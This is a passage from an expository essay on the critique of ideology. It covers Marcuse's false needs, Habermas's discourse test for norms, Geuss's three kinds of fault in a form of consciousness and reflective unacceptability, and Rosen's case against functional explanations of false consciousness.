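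Marcuse accepted that satisfying false needs makes people happy. He called the result "euphoria in unhappiness" and conceded that the new way of life was much better than the old one. This worried him because people who found their souls in their cars and hi-fi sets had no reason to want a different society. A typist might be as well made up as her employer's daughter, and both families might watch the same programmes and visit the same resorts. Marcuse argued that this shows the typist has come to share the needs that keep the existing order going, not that classes have disappeared.

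Only the effects of a need, not its origin, can show that it is false, because Marcuse held that society shapes all human needs beyond the biological ones. The typist's wish to read novels came from outside her just as much as her wish for lipstick. Marcuse's standard for judging effects was the fullest development of all individuals that the available resources allow. By that standard, one might condemn the need for an appliance that its maker designed to break after three years, since people must work longer to replace it. The need to relax is a much less convincing example, because typists would get tired in a just society too. Anyone who claims that their Saturday evenings support the system should explain how.

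The typist may object that she knows what she likes. Marcuse agreed that individuals must decide which of their needs are true, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. He wrote that their answer is not really their own as long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them.

Marcuse saw that discounting the typist's word could seem to license paternalism, since someone else would apparently have to decide for her. He denied that this follows. No tribunal, he wrote, can justly claim the right to decide which needs people should develop and satisfy. His position is coherent. A doctor who doubts a sedated patient's consent may not go ahead and operate; she has to wait until the patient wakes up. Marcuse could likewise discount the typist's answer without claiming any authority to overrule it.

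The defence protects the typist from coercion, but Marcuse had already judged most of her pleasures false before she was free to reply. His judgement does not read like a guess about what she would say later, because he also wrote that people must undo their repressive needs in the interest of the happy individual herself. He called it "paradoxical and scandalous" to impose reason on a whole society, but questioned whether a society that manages its own population so thoroughly has the right to ridicule the idea.

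The comparison with the doctor also fails because a doctor can tell when a sedative has worn off, whereas it is unclear who could tell when the typist is free enough to judge her needs. If she decides, she relies on the judgement that Marcuse has told us not to trust. If a theorist decides, he becomes the tribunal that Marcuse called reprehensible. If people who are already free decide, someone has to certify them first. And if a theorist counted her as free only once she stopped wanting the lipstick, no answer she gave could show that Marcuse was wrong about her.

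Marcuse stated much of this problem himself. He asked how people who have been effectively dominated could create the conditions of freedom, and he accepted that liberation replaces one kind of conditioning with another. So he could not wait for a person whom society had never influenced. To stop the regress, he needed signs that a person is free which anyone could recognise without relying on her answer about what she needs. He offered hints, such as freedom from the daily struggle to earn a living, but he thought the new freedoms could be described only in negative terms.

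### What would people have agreed to?

Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt in the 1950s, tried to supply such signs. In *Legitimation Crisis*, published in German in 1973, he moved the question from needs to norms, the rules that tell people how they ought to act. He asked whether the typist and everyone else affected by a norm would have agreed to it in an open discussion, so he no longer had to ask whether she should want lipstick.

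Habermas's argument starts from what it means to call a norm binding. Two neighbours with babies agree to keep quiet after ten at night. If the agreement rests only on what each of them wants, it is hard to explain why one still owes the other quiet after his own child has grown up. Habermas concluded that people who call a norm binding imply that they could defend it with reasons the others would accept.

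Habermas then described the discussion that would test a norm. Nobody may exclude a participant, topic or contribution, unless it has nothing to do with testing the norm. The participants use no force except that of the better argument, and their only motive is to find out together whether the norm is right. They may also question how each of them interprets his or her own needs, so nobody's present wishes are beyond discussion. Habermas thought that if they all accept the norm under these conditions, it expresses an interest that they really share, which he called a "generalizable interest".

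A critic of ideology applies the test to a society where no such discussion has taken place. The critic asks which norms its members would have accepted if they had decided through one, given their level of technology and adequate knowledge of what their society needs in order to function. (Rosen complains that this assumes a society that maintains itself.) The critic then compares those norms with the ones people actually live by. Habermas called an interest a suppressed generalizable interest when everyone could have agreed on it, but the existing norms fail to serve it and limits on discussion keep people from noticing. He thought ideologies work by setting such limits inconspicuously.

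Habermas accepted a compromise as justified only if the parties had roughly equal power and could not agree on a common interest. A defender of the norm that a factory's owners alone decide when to close it, while the union bargains over pay, might call it a fair compromise because each side got something. But an owner who can move production to another country has much more power than workers with mortgages, so this bargain fails the first condition. Habermas argued that even equals would have to discuss their interests openly to learn whether these really conflict.

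So the critic imagines the discussion. Workers, shareholders and local shopkeepers all attend, the accounts are open, and nobody risks a job by speaking. The workers propose a year's notice before any closure. The shareholders object that customers will leave as soon as they hear of it. If the accounts show that most customers have long contracts and would stay, and the shareholders admit that they would want the notice too if they were workers, then everyone has an interest in the new rule, and the existing norm suppresses that interest. If the accounts instead show that an announcement would bankrupt the firm within a month, and the workers conclude that secrecy is better for them as well, then the existing norm survives for reasons that the workers accept.

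Habermas called the result of such an exercise hypothetical, and said that only a real discussion among the people concerned could confirm it directly. He also allowed indirect evidence from open conflicts, because he assumed that what people fight for in them is close to what they would argue for in a free discussion. The critic's conclusion is supported if workers in several towns have gone on strike over sudden closures, and weakened if they have had every opportunity to do so but have only ever struck over pay.

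Habermas's approach has several advantages over Marcuse's. The critic can condemn the rule about closures without telling people how to spend their free time. The critic also doesn't need a list of true human needs, which Habermas thought no theory of human drives had been able to justify. Most importantly, Habermas described the conditions of a free judgement without saying what the judgement would be. The critic can find out whether the chairman kept closures off the agenda, or whether a worker who spoke up lost her job, without first deciding whether a year's notice is a good idea.

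Habermas's approach leaves part of the original problem unaddressed. If the members of a contented society have agreed on their norms in open discussion, he has no complaint about what they want. He could at most question the norms under which they came to want it, such as those that allow companies to advertise to children.

### Can anyone know what they would have said?

Habermas's critics doubt that anyone can work out how a discussion that never took place would have ended. The discussion in the factory example could end in two ways, depending on what the accounts showed. In many cases, though, the participants disagree about values, which no accounts could settle, so the result depends on what sort of people the critic imagines taking part.

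The daughter who believes she owes her father obedience is a case of this kind. In the imagined discussion she has no reason to fear him, and she may question anything. If she enters it with her present convictions, she may listen to every argument and still sincerely agree that daughters should obey. If the critic removes those convictions because her father instilled them, she will probably reject the norm, but then the critic has largely decided her answer. Habermas would say that she can revise her view of her own needs during the discussion. That is plausible, but the critic still can't infer from it what she would conclude. Real people who argue for a long time sometimes converge and sometimes move further apart, and the outcome can depend on who speaks first.

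Habermas gave the theorist the role of an advocate who simulates a discussion between groups with opposed interests. But these groups have usually been arguing for years already. Misgeld (1981), in *Habermas's Retreat from Hermeneutics*, warns that theorists of society cannot proceed as if its members had never raised such questions themselves. A theorist who has not listened to these groups is likely to attribute opinions to them that come from the theory.

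A real discussion would be better evidence, but none fully meets Habermas's conditions, if only because time is limited. Suppose the town does hold a meeting and votes to leave closures to the owners. The critic can always say that the meeting was not free enough, much as Marcuse could say that the typist was not. Marcuse's regress returns, but in a milder form, because the critic of the meeting has to name the person who was afraid to speak or the question that the chairman ruled out, and the townspeople can check whether the claim is true.

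## What does Geuss say can be wrong with a form of consciousness?

Critics who accused people of false consciousness seldom said exactly what was wrong with those people's beliefs. The American philosopher Raymond Geuss tried to do so in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). He had studied Adorno closely as a student in Freiburg in the late 1960s. In an interview, *Zwischen kritischer Reflexion und Handlungsorientierung* (Geuss and Prinz 2012), he traced all his philosophical work back to the basic idea of ideology critique.

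Geuss calls the target of ideology critique a "form of consciousness", meaning a collection of beliefs, attitudes and dispositions. In the father's household it might include the belief that he is devoted to his family, a feeling that daughters should obey, and a habit of falling silent when he speaks. Only the belief can be false in the ordinary sense, so a critic who calls the whole collection false needs to explain what "false" means for the rest.

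### Three uses of one word

An anthropologist, a social critic and a party organiser may each mean something different by a group's "ideology". The anthropologist uses the word descriptively. In its broadest descriptive sense, it covers a group's beliefs, desires, values, art and rituals, so every group has an ideology. Groups that share a ritual may hold different beliefs about it. Geuss thinks it would be amazing if Italian peasants in 1600 and English Catholics in Toronto in 1950 had the same beliefs about baptism, which both practised. We also cannot infer a belief's effects from its subject, since a doctrine about the gods may mainly regulate trade.

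A critic who uses "ideology" in what Geuss calls the pejorative, or critical, sense thinks that people are deluded about themselves, their society or their interests, and wants to free them from the delusion. Explaining how the delusion arose may help to convince them, but it is not the main purpose. Geuss adds that in most of the interesting cases the delusion is not a factual error, however sophisticated.

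The organiser uses "ideology" in a positive sense, for an outlook that a group needs and may not have yet. Lenin wrote of socialist ideology in this way. Nobody could discover such an outlook by surveying workers, because somebody has to create it. If the daughters of a patriarchal society met to work out why they should not have to obey, they would be creating an ideology in the positive sense, though it could still turn out to be a delusion.

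### Mistakes in the belief

Geuss sorts the faults a critic might find in a form of consciousness into three kinds. What he calls epistemic faults lie in the beliefs themselves and are often mistakes about what sort of belief one has.

A daughter who says she obeys her father because "the father is the head of the family" is using what sounds like a description as a judgement about who ought to decide. Counting the households in which fathers make the decisions would support the description but not the judgement, so she has mistaken a value judgement for a fact. If she thinks that nature put men in charge, she has mistaken something people do for something outside their control. Geuss calls this an "objectification" mistake and cites Marx's chapter on commodity fetishism as the classic treatment.

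A family may also mistake one member's interest for everyone's. The father wants to move to the city for a better job, and they all talk about how good the move will be for "us", though his wife will lose her shop.

Geuss's remaining example is a belief that comes true because people act on it. For instance, if families school only their sons because they believe men handle affairs better, the men will come to handle affairs better. He sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief, as long as people know that acting on it makes it true. The mistake is to give the daughters' incompetence as a reason for not schooling them, as though the family had merely discovered it.

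The critic needs a sound theory of knowledge to make these accusations. Geuss illustrates this with the early positivists, who held that a statement conveys information about the world only if observation could verify it. By that standard, any theology presented as knowledge is ideological, because those who hold it are mistaken about the status of its statements. A believer who rejects the standard has no reason to accept the accusation. Similarly, the critic who tells the daughter that she has confused a value with a fact must be right about how the two differ.

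### Bad effects

A functional criticism condemns a form of consciousness for what it does, usually for helping to keep some people in power over others. Geuss distinguishes supporting power from justifying it. The belief that a ruling class is strong and ruthless may prevent a rebellion, but nobody could use it to show that the class rules rightfully. Likewise, the belief that "Father will throw out anyone who defies him" keeps the daughters obedient without giving them any reason to think they ought to obey.

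He also warns against overstating how much a belief helps an arrangement to last. The belief may help without being enough to preserve the arrangement, and even if it is enough, another belief might do equally well. For example, daughters who stopped trusting their father might still obey him because their priest told them to.

Habermas says that ideologies support *Herrschaft*, a German word for rule or domination. To see why this should count against a belief, Geuss tries out stricter and stricter meanings of the word. If it means only the power to frustrate what people want, a father has it when he keeps matches from a toddler. No society can satisfy every wish, so some frustration must be legitimate. Geuss then adds that those who hold the power must claim it is rightful and those under it must accept the claim. This distinguishes a ruler from a gang of looters, but the claim may be valid.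 Next he adds that the power is unequal, with some people holding it over others. But he points out that Marxists themselves think unequal power has been necessary at certain stages of history, and that there seems no point in questioning the legitimacy of something a society cannot do without.

That leaves "surplus" domination, meaning more domination than a society needs to maintain and reproduce itself, which is also hard to define. Geuss imagines a poor society that depends on large irrigation works, where priests rule the peasants and demand extra sacrifices from them to stay in charge. Marcuse would count the extra sacrifices as surplus repression, but Habermas would not if rule by priests were the only way such a society could function. Even if everyone agreed on what was surplus, the critic would still have to explain why it is always wrong. Geuss raises this question in his discussion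 of functional criticism but does not answer it there.

A belief's usefulness to the father is therefore not by itself an objection to it. The critic also has to show that the family could manage with less obedience, and that it would be wrong to demand more than the family needs. Geoffrey Hawthorn, in his London Review of Books review *Ideal Speech*, took Geuss to have shown that functional criticisms depend on the other two kinds.

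Bad effects do not make a belief false either. Whether the father loves his children does not depend on whether the belief that he does strengthens his authority. Some forms of consciousness may draw attention away from an injustice without involving any false belief. In a 1982 review of Geuss's book for The New York Review of Books, Quentin Skinner suggested that one might describe the British monarchy's role in this way. A person who learns what effects her attitudes have may well want to be rid of them. But Geuss points out that people also have grounds to give up attitudes that are nasty, ugly or insensitive, and such attitudes need not be delusions.

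### Discreditable origins

Genetic criticism concerns how people came to hold a belief, or their motives for holding it. One model is Engels's thinker, who does not know his real motives. Another comes from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who regarded forms of consciousness as expressions of the experience of a particular class.

Geuss doubts that a class origin is a reason to reject a form of consciousness. An outlook that grew out of one class's life may be of no use to another. A knight's code of honour, for example, deals with problems a shopkeeper doesn't have. The code's history explains why it doesn't suit him, but his reason for rejecting it is that it doesn't suit him, and he can see that without knowing the history. A doctrine that began among factory owners may well present their interest as everyone's. In a passage Skinner quotes, Geuss says that the origin is then "at best a more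 or less reliable indicator" of that mistake.

He finds more promise in an analogy with psychoanalysis, which the Frankfurt School often drew. On this view, ideologies are collective rationalisations, which people accept from motives they *could not* acknowledge. Geuss explains "could not" with the example of someone who habitually does good out of a vanity he doesn't admit. If he discovers the vanity, he may lose some enthusiasm, but he can still see that doing good is right and may carry on. By contrast, people who had to acknowledge their motive for accepting an ideology would see that they had no reason to accept it.

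Hawthorn mentions Nietzsche's account of Christianity as perhaps a rare example. Nietzsche claimed that Christianity grew out of hatred, envy and resentment. If he was right, Christians could hardly admit that they preach love because they hate, since their own teaching condemns that motive. He may have been wrong, though, and Geuss wonders whether people ever really hold a belief only because of such a motive. Most people who hold a value for a bad reason can also think of other reasons for it.

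### Each fault by itself

A belief held within a single family could have any one of these faults without the other two. Suppose the father has died, and his grown children, who live in different towns, read his affectionate letters and conclude that men are devoted to their children by nature. They have mistaken something about one man, or about how their society raises men, for a law of nature. But the belief gives nobody power over them, and they would not be embarrassed to say how they reached it.

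Now suppose he is alive, and that a daughter has watched him for twenty years and seen that he really does put his family first, so she lets him decide where she lives and whom she marries. Her belief is true and she has good evidence for it. But it still helps to maintain a rule the family could do without, so its only possible fault is functional.

For an example of a purely genetic fault, suppose he is old and penniless, lives in a rented room and has no say over anyone. His son maintains that he was a devoted father. This is true, and the neighbours could confirm it, but the son has never asked them. The son believes it because it lets him look down on his wife's family, and he could not admit this to himself.

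In real households, the three kinds of fault are rarely so separate. Geuss thinks an interesting theory of ideology will connect at least two of them, and that a critic should be clear about which one the theory starts from.

### Reflective unacceptability

Geuss suggests that a belief may depend on its holders not knowing where it came from or what it does. A belief is *reflectively unacceptable* if its holders would give it up on learning how and why they came to hold it.

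Suppose a daughter believes that fathers are devoted because she read it at school in a book she thought was by an independent scholar. She then learns that an association of fathers paid for the book in order to keep daughters at home. She doesn't think a book written for that purpose is good evidence about fathers, and she has no other evidence, so she gives up the belief.

Fathers may still be devoted. She was mistaken about why she believed it, and without that mistake she would have stopped believing it. A critic can point this out without committing the genetic fallacy.

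Learning about a value's effects can also lead someone to give it up. A daughter may value obedience because she thinks it keeps the family together, and stop valuing it when she learns that it mainly provides her brother with money. Geuss can therefore call an attitude or a habit a delusion, even though neither can be true or false, if a person keeps it only because she doesn't know its effects.

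As with the two supporters of absolute monarchy, the exposure undermines the belief only in people who based it on what the critic exposed. A sister who has seen their father go without food can keep the belief, so the critic cannot condemn it for everyone.

It also matters why someone gives up a belief. A daughter might be so angry about the book that she stops believing anything good of fathers, including things for which she has excellent evidence. Her anger wouldn't make those beliefs reflectively unacceptable in the sense Geuss needs. For that, what she learns must show her that she has no good reason to hold them.

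### Whose standards count?

The daughter gave up her belief because she thought paid propaganda was poor evidence. Someone with other standards might not have minded. Geuss reports that Adorno and Habermas disagree about where these standards come from.

Adorno, as Geuss presents him, starts with particular people at a particular time, who have their own ideas about what makes a belief acceptable and a life good. They feel frustrated when they try to live by those ideas. The critic shows them that one of their beliefs is unacceptable by their own standards and contributes to their frustration. People in another century might need a different criticism or none at all.

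Habermas wanted standards that bind anyone who speaks. He argued, in outline, that people who talk to one another anticipate a situation in which they could talk freely, under the conditions of his discourse test. They are therefore tacitly committed to the same view of what counts as coercion. In a passage quoted by Hawthorn, Geuss says Habermas thought he could show that all agents must reject any part of their outlook that they could have acquired only under coercion.

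Geuss found this very hard to believe. He asked whether we should attribute such a commitment to Egyptians before the pharaohs, French serfs of the ninth century and Yanomamö tribesmen of the early twentieth. The idea that truth comes out of free discussion is fairly recent. Geuss called Habermas's argument "a transcendental deduction of a series of non-facts". A transcendental argument starts from something people do, such as speaking, and works back to what must be true for them to do it at all.

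The disagreement matters most in a society where people regard a father's word as the best evidence there is. A daughter there who learns that she believes in her father only because he told her to is delighted, since she can imagine no better reason. A critic who follows Adorno would have to find something else in her outlook that conflicts with this, perhaps a proverb that no man should judge his own case. If there is nothing, the critic has no argument that she is bound to accept. A critic who follows Habermas could argue that she is committed to free discussion whether she knows it or not. The critic can make that argument in every society, but it attributes to her a principle she has never heard of.

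Geuss was still arguing against Habermas nearly forty years later. In *The last nineteenth century German philosopher*, Geuss (2019) praised Adorno and the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated communication as an open-ended process whose rules may change. Seyla Benhabib had defended Habermas by saying that he only analyses what we presuppose when we speak. Geuss replied in *Presuppositions*, published by the Hannah Arendt Center, that this missed the point. He wrote that what people can know is limited and changes, and that there is no "ideal speech situation" beyond it to appeal to.

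Habermas's defenders think that Geuss oversimplifies Habermas's views. The historian Martin Jay, in *Geuss, Habermas, and the Rose of Unreason*, points to Habermas's long effort to move away from Kant's universal reason. Geuss also complains that the German word *Verständigung*, which Habermas uses for reaching an understanding, can mean either that others understand you or that they accept what you say. For example, a daughter may want her father to understand why she is leaving without expecting him to agree. James Gordon Finlayson, in *Happy Birthday Jürgen Habermas*, finds it odd that Geuss assumes Habermas never thought about this distinction, given that a theory of meaning and understanding has been central to Habermas's work since the 1970s.

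Jay's reply only partly helps Habermas, because the less universal Habermas's standards become, the harder it is for him to say that the contented daughter is already committed to them.

### Two routes to real interests

Critics of ideology usually say both that people's reasons are poor and that people act against their own interests. The critics then have to explain how someone's interests could differ from what she wants.

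Geuss begins by defining a need as whatever a person or a society requires in order to function successfully, according to the passages quoted in *On Needs and Interests* (2006), a set of reader's notes on the book. People have an interest in whatever they need, even if they don't know that they need it. More generally, someone's interests concern how her desires could fit together into a coherent good life. Geuss's simplest example is a man who wants to spend all his waking hours drinking gin. Skinner thinks the example answers those who find all talk of real interests paternalistic, because a friend may see better than the drinker what would be good for him, much as doctors may for the people who consult them, and there is nothing sinister in saying so.

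The drinker's real interests are easy to identify, because gin on that scale will ruin almost any life he might want. It is harder to identify the real interests of a woman who wants to obey her father, and Geuss describes two ways of finding out what they are.

One approach is to ask what she would want if she had perfect knowledge. This works well when she wants something as a means. If she obeys because she wrongly thinks unmarried women starve, better information will change her mind. But she may want to obey for its own sake, because she grew up in a house where nobody praised her for anything else. She could learn every fact about households, including the history of her own wishes, and still have those wishes. It is also unclear what perfect knowledge would include. She might have to live independently for some years to know what it is like, and by then she would be a different person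 with different tastes.

The other is to ask what she would want if she had formed her wishes in good conditions, without deprivation or coercion and with at least basic correct information. This deals with the effects of her childhood, which more information might not have changed. But it is hard to say which conditions are good. Enough to eat and no beatings are uncontroversial, but it is less clear whether she should also have grown up among women who earn their own living, or in a religious community. Critics who choose the first have already partly decided what she will want. The woman she would have become may also have little in common with her. Someone who had never been poor might see no point in saving, but it doesn't follow that the actual woman, who has been poor and may be again, has no interest in it.

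Each route supplies something the other lacks, so it is natural to require both knowledge and freedom. This requirement rules out the starving and the misinformed. But it leaves open how much freedom is enough, and two free and well-informed women might still want different lives.

Skinner adds a possibility that Geuss does not discuss. There might be good reasons for a person to do something even if she would not want to do it after the fullest reflection. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel have defended reasons of this sort. A critic who appealed to them would not have to guess what the daughter would want, but nothing she could say on reflection would count against the critic.

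### Confirmation by assent

*Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* quotes Geuss as saying that if a critical theory is to give us knowledge, we would like to know what would confirm it and what would show it to be false. Unlike a theory in astronomy, a critical theory makes claims about what the people it describes would think of their own beliefs if they were informed and free, so their opinion is part of the evidence. On Geuss's account, the theory must be right about the facts, and those people must also be able to accept it freely as an account of themselves.

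Suppose a visitor tells the daughters that they accept their father's rule only because he chose their schoolbooks, and that they would reject it if they knew this and had nothing to fear. Anyone can check who chose the books. To find out whether the rest is true, the visitor has to tell the daughters the theory, make sure nobody will punish them for their answers, and listen. If they say they were deceived and now see no reason to obey, the theory has passed an important test.

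The test may be circular. The visitor uses the theory's account of coercion to decide which answers are free, and then cites those answers as confirmation of the theory.

A theory can describe the test it has to pass without guaranteeing that it will pass. The visitor could say beforehand what will count as free. A daughter must have some money of her own, she must have heard both sides, and her father must have no way to punish her. Suppose ten daughters meet these conditions, and seven still think their fathers should decide. If the visitor accepts this as evidence against the theory, there is nothing wrong with the procedure. If the visitor instead adds a condition that only those seven fail to meet, no answer can count against the theory, as with Marcuse's typist.

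Fixing the conditions in advance doesn't show that they are the right ones. The father might write his own list, which says a daughter is free to judge only when she is calm, devout and away from troublemakers. The visitor could let the daughters choose between the lists, which would be in Adorno's spirit, but their ideas about good judgement may come from the same schoolbooks. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2020) argues that under ideology, testing political views against people's considered judgements risks favouring the status quo. If the visitor chooses instead, the daughters may reasonably ask what right the visitor has to decide for them.

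People can also assent too easily. A woman who has joined a sect will often say, a few months later, that she used to be blind and can now see. She may have heard no threats and may sincerely prefer her new life. If agreeing afterwards were enough to confirm a theory, the sect's doctrine would be as well confirmed as any critical theory.

Geuss suggests a further check when he says that a critical theory is "reflective", because it is partly about how social theories arise and when people should accept them. Ng (2025) also follows Geuss in holding that ideology critique belongs to the domain it criticises. So the daughters should ask about the visitor what they asked about their father. They would have to learn how the visitor persuaded them, what was left out and who paid for the journey, and see whether they still agreed. Learning similar things about their own recruitment would presumably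 weaken the faith of many recruits to a sect. The check is useful but not decisive, because some would still believe as firmly as before.

By contrast, the political theorist Mark Bevir (1996) argues in *Ideology as Distorted Belief* that a critic who wants to call beliefs distorted, without claiming privileged access to the truth, must look at the inner constitution of people's consciousness. Geuss has grown more doubtful about discussion itself. In a 2019 essay for *The Point*, he argued that Habermas's ideal of free discussion is both incoherent and ideological.

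Even if all the daughters freely agreed with the visitor, this would confirm only part of what a critical theory is meant to do. By Geuss's definition, it should also emancipate people from a coercion that they partly impose on themselves. Skinner doubts that insight does this, because an institution can continue under its own momentum after everyone has stopped believing in it. The daughters may no longer think that their father has any right to rule, but he still owns the house. Their brother, who will inherit it, may have understood the whole discussion perfectly and decided to support his father. As Skinner points out, an arrangement that harms some people may serve the real interests of others, and those who endorse it need not be suffering from false consciousness.

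## Why does Rosen reject the theory of ideology?

If an arrangement can continue after people stop believing in it, perhaps their belief never kept it going. The philosopher Michael Rosen took this possibility seriously in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), a history of the theory of ideology that ends by rejecting the theory. He restated the argument and answered his critics in a 2000 article.

Rosen finds two claims in Adorno's phrase "necessary false consciousness". The first is that oppressive societies are full of false consciousness, and the second is that they produce it because they need it to survive. "Necessary" has to mean more than "caused", since everything has causes. It means that certain beliefs and values help to preserve the social order, and that this is why people have them. Rosen accepts that people can be in false consciousness, but he denies that there is good evidence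 that societies produce the false consciousness they need.

### What Rosen accepts

Rosen calls a value "false" when it goes against the interests of the person who holds it. Suppose a landowner and his tenant both think that tenants should defer to landowners. The value may be "false" in the tenant, whose deference keeps his rent high, but not in the landowner, who collects the rent. This is odd, but it fits the theory's purpose, which is to explain why people put up with arrangements that harm them. The landowner benefits from deference, so his support for it needs no such explanation.

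Some philosophers object that a critic has no right to tell other people what they ought to think. Rosen replies that people regularly decide that they themselves were wrong to think or feel something. He sees no reason in principle why an observer couldn't make the same kind of judgement about someone else, as long as the observer can justify it. He also thinks critics need only distinguish true statements from false ones, which doesn't require a grand theory of truth. Even a philosopher who denies that true statements correspond to reality still distinguishes "Paris is south of London", which is true, from "Paris is south of Rome", which is false.

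Rosen also doubts that false consciousness, where it exists, is much like a creed. The tenants may have no doctrine about why landowners deserve to rule. He thinks it more plausible that they lack a common awareness of their shared interests.

### The owl and the giraffe

An owl eats a mouse because eating it helps the owl survive, and giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves. Both are functional explanations, but Rosen, following the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, points out that an owl is an organism that maintains itself, whereas a species is only a large number of individual animals and can't grow a neck to meet its needs.

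The explanation of the neck works because biologists can add a story about individual giraffes. Those that happened to be born with longer necks ate better and left more young, which inherited the longer necks, and over many generations the whole population changed. Cohen calls this kind of story an "elaborating explanation".

Someone might say that workers respect private property because their respect keeps capitalism stable. If a society is like an owl, that explanation might be enough. If it is more like a species, the theorist has to explain how the actions of individual workers, employers and teachers lead to beliefs that stabilise it, as breeding and survival lead to useful necks.

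Rosen would accept that societies maintain themselves as organisms do if this assumption gave good explanations that other theories couldn't match, since he doesn't insist that only individuals are real. But he thinks it isn't clear that societies, as a rule, produce the beliefs they need. The French monarchy didn't manage it in 1789, nor did the Russian one in 1917. A defender might answer that these monarchies fell because their ideologies had stopped working, much as an animal dies when its heart fails. But if a regime's survival shows that its ideology works, and its collapse shows that its ideology has stopped working, no regime's history could count against the theory. Rosen also says that Marxists have nothing comparable to natural selection to support their theory.

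Rosen thinks later theorists make the same assumption without arguing for it. Althusser asked how capitalist relations of production are reproduced, and so took for granted that something secures their reproduction. Habermas wrote that once belief in the fairness of exchange had collapsed, political power required a new justification, and that a substitute therefore appeared. The French philosopher Michel Foucault rejected much of Marxism, but he too wrote that we are forced to produce the truth that society "has need" of in order to function. Rosen objects that a need doesn't bring about its own satisfaction. He also distrusts the picture of society as an organism because he thinks its appeal was not purely rational.

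### Cohen's defence and Elster's objection

Cohen's *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) gave the most careful defence of functional explanation in Marxism. Left Voice quotes his view that the superstructure has "the function of stabilizing the economic structure", a view that would apply to many legal and political ideas.

Functional explanations face an obvious difficulty because effects come after their causes. The fact that respect for property calmed a strike in 1850 can't explain why it arose in 1700. Cohen agreed that an event's effects can't explain it, so he took functional explanations to explain a thing by its tendency to have a certain effect. Before any giraffe had a long neck, it was already true that long necks would help giraffes in their surroundings, and this can help explain why long necks became common. Similarly, it might already have been true in 1700 that respect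 for property would steady a commercial society.

Cohen also denied that one must know the mechanism before accepting such an explanation. In a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that before Darwin worked out how it happens, he already believed that organisms have useful features because those features are useful. This belief was not unscientific, and Darwin's later discovery vindicated it. Cohen thought that Marx similarly had the explanations but not the mechanisms. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that Darwin had made talk of usefulness to the species unnecessary. A biologist need only say how differences in neck length affected which giraffes survived and bred. If Singer is right, then a theorist who found the mechanism behind an ideology could describe how the belief spread without talking about what society needs.

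Even on Cohen's view, a theorist without a mechanism needs other evidence. Naturalists before Darwin had plenty, because they had found in many species that body parts suited the animal's way of life. A Marxist would need to find that, in many societies, stabilising beliefs regularly appear where they would help and not where they wouldn't. Rosen objects that Marxists lack both this evidence and the mechanism.

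Cohen did suggest four kinds of mechanism in his book, which he called purposive, Darwinian, Lamarckian and self-deceptive. Sermons in a mining town can illustrate them. In a purposive case, the mine owner pays for a chapel because he expects its sermons to keep the miners quiet. In a Darwinian case, preachers preach different things for their own reasons, but only those whose sermons please the owner keep their jobs. In a Lamarckian case, each preacher gradually adjusts his sermons to suit the owner and passes them on to his successor. In a self-deceptive case, the owner believes sermons on the duty of obedience because they suit him, but doesn't admit this to himself.

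These mechanisms are all plausible, and none requires society to be an organism. But they mostly explain what preachers preach and owners believe, and the miners may ignore the sermon. They also select for whatever pleases the owner, who may be wrong about what keeps a mining town stable. For example, a sermon telling miners to be grateful for a wage cut might please him but start a riot.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticised Cohen's approach in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). He accepts functional explanation in biology, where natural selection operates quite generally, but thinks social life offers no comparable basis for it. As Buchanan and Levinson report, he also complains that one can always think of some function for a thing, and leave it vague enough to fit opposite facts. For instance, one can say that strict schools train obedient workers, and that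 relaxed schools persuade workers that they live in a free society. Buchanan and Levinson reply that bad functional explanations don't discredit good ones, any more than bad causal explanations discredit good causal explanations. That seems right, but anyone who defends a functional explanation still has to show that it is a good one.

One attempt to do so, Philosophy Talk's *The Paradoxes of Ideology* (2015), borrows Ruth Millikan's account of natural purposes from the philosophy of biology. On this account, a thing's purpose is whatever its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals kept producing more hearts. Beliefs are copied too. According to Philosophy Talk, white supremacism spread in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries alongside the transatlantic slave trade. Planters, shipbuilders and insurers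 with ordinary moral feelings would have found slavery harder to accept if they had thought Africans their equals. Most of them held the belief sincerely, rather than inventing it as a trick, and passed it on. On Millikan's account, the advantages it brought them became its purpose.

This is a real mechanism, and historians could look for evidence of it, for example by checking whether the belief spread faster among people with money in the trade. But it only explains why the belief spread among those who gained from it, and gives no reason to expect enslaved people to believe it. The belief also spread at least partly because it eased slave traders' consciences. That may have helped to preserve slavery, but the theory Rosen rejects has to explain the belief by its effect of preserving the social order, which is a different effect from easing consciences.

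### An argument in four steps

A Marxist who can't point to a mechanism may still infer that there must be one. Rosen sets out the reasoning as follows.

1. Contemporary societies are capitalist, and therefore exploitative, and therefore oppressive.
2. Their members accept them.
3. So their members must suffer from false consciousness.
4. This false consciousness is no accident, so it is reasonable to assume that the societies produced it.

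Many people would dispute the first claim, but Rosen grants it for the sake of argument. He thinks the moves to the third and fourth claims are both highly dubious.

The inference from acceptance to false consciousness depends on what "accept" means. If it means only that people go to work and obey the law, their obedience doesn't show what they believe, as with the subjects of La Boétie's tyrant. A weaver who hates the mill but turns up every morning at six isn't deluded about it. If "accept" means that people think the society is rightful, the inference is stronger, but it requires evidence other than their obedience that they do think so, and the evidence on what subordinate groups believe is mixed. Even sincere approval might rest on a reasonable judgement that the available alternatives are worse.

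Showing that people have false consciousness also doesn't show where it came from. Suppose the weaver does believe that the mill owner deserves his fortune. He may have got this belief from a religion much older than the mill, a common tendency to assume that people get what they deserve, or a pamphlet that the owner paid for. Even if life in a mill town gave him the belief, it doesn't follow that the town produced it because mills need weavers who believe it. Marx's account of wages has the same problem, since payment by the day could mislead workers whether or not anyone gained from their mistake.

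### Do interests shape everyone's ideas, or only the rulers'?

Marxists often answer that none of this is mysterious. Rulers naturally form ideas that suit them, and they control the schools and the press, so their ideas become dominant. Rosen thinks this answer exposes an inconsistency in Marxism.

Marxists generally hold that people's interests shape their ideas, which explains why mill owners think profit is a fair reward for risk. By the same principle, weavers should form ideas that serve their own interests, and think that the profit is owed to them. But Marxists abandon the principle here and say that weavers absorb the owners' ideas from institutions the owners control. Rosen finds it easy to believe that people who benefit from a system will think well of it. The theory needs to explain why the people who lose by it agree, and in their case Marxists assume that people absorb ideas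 passively instead of forming their own.

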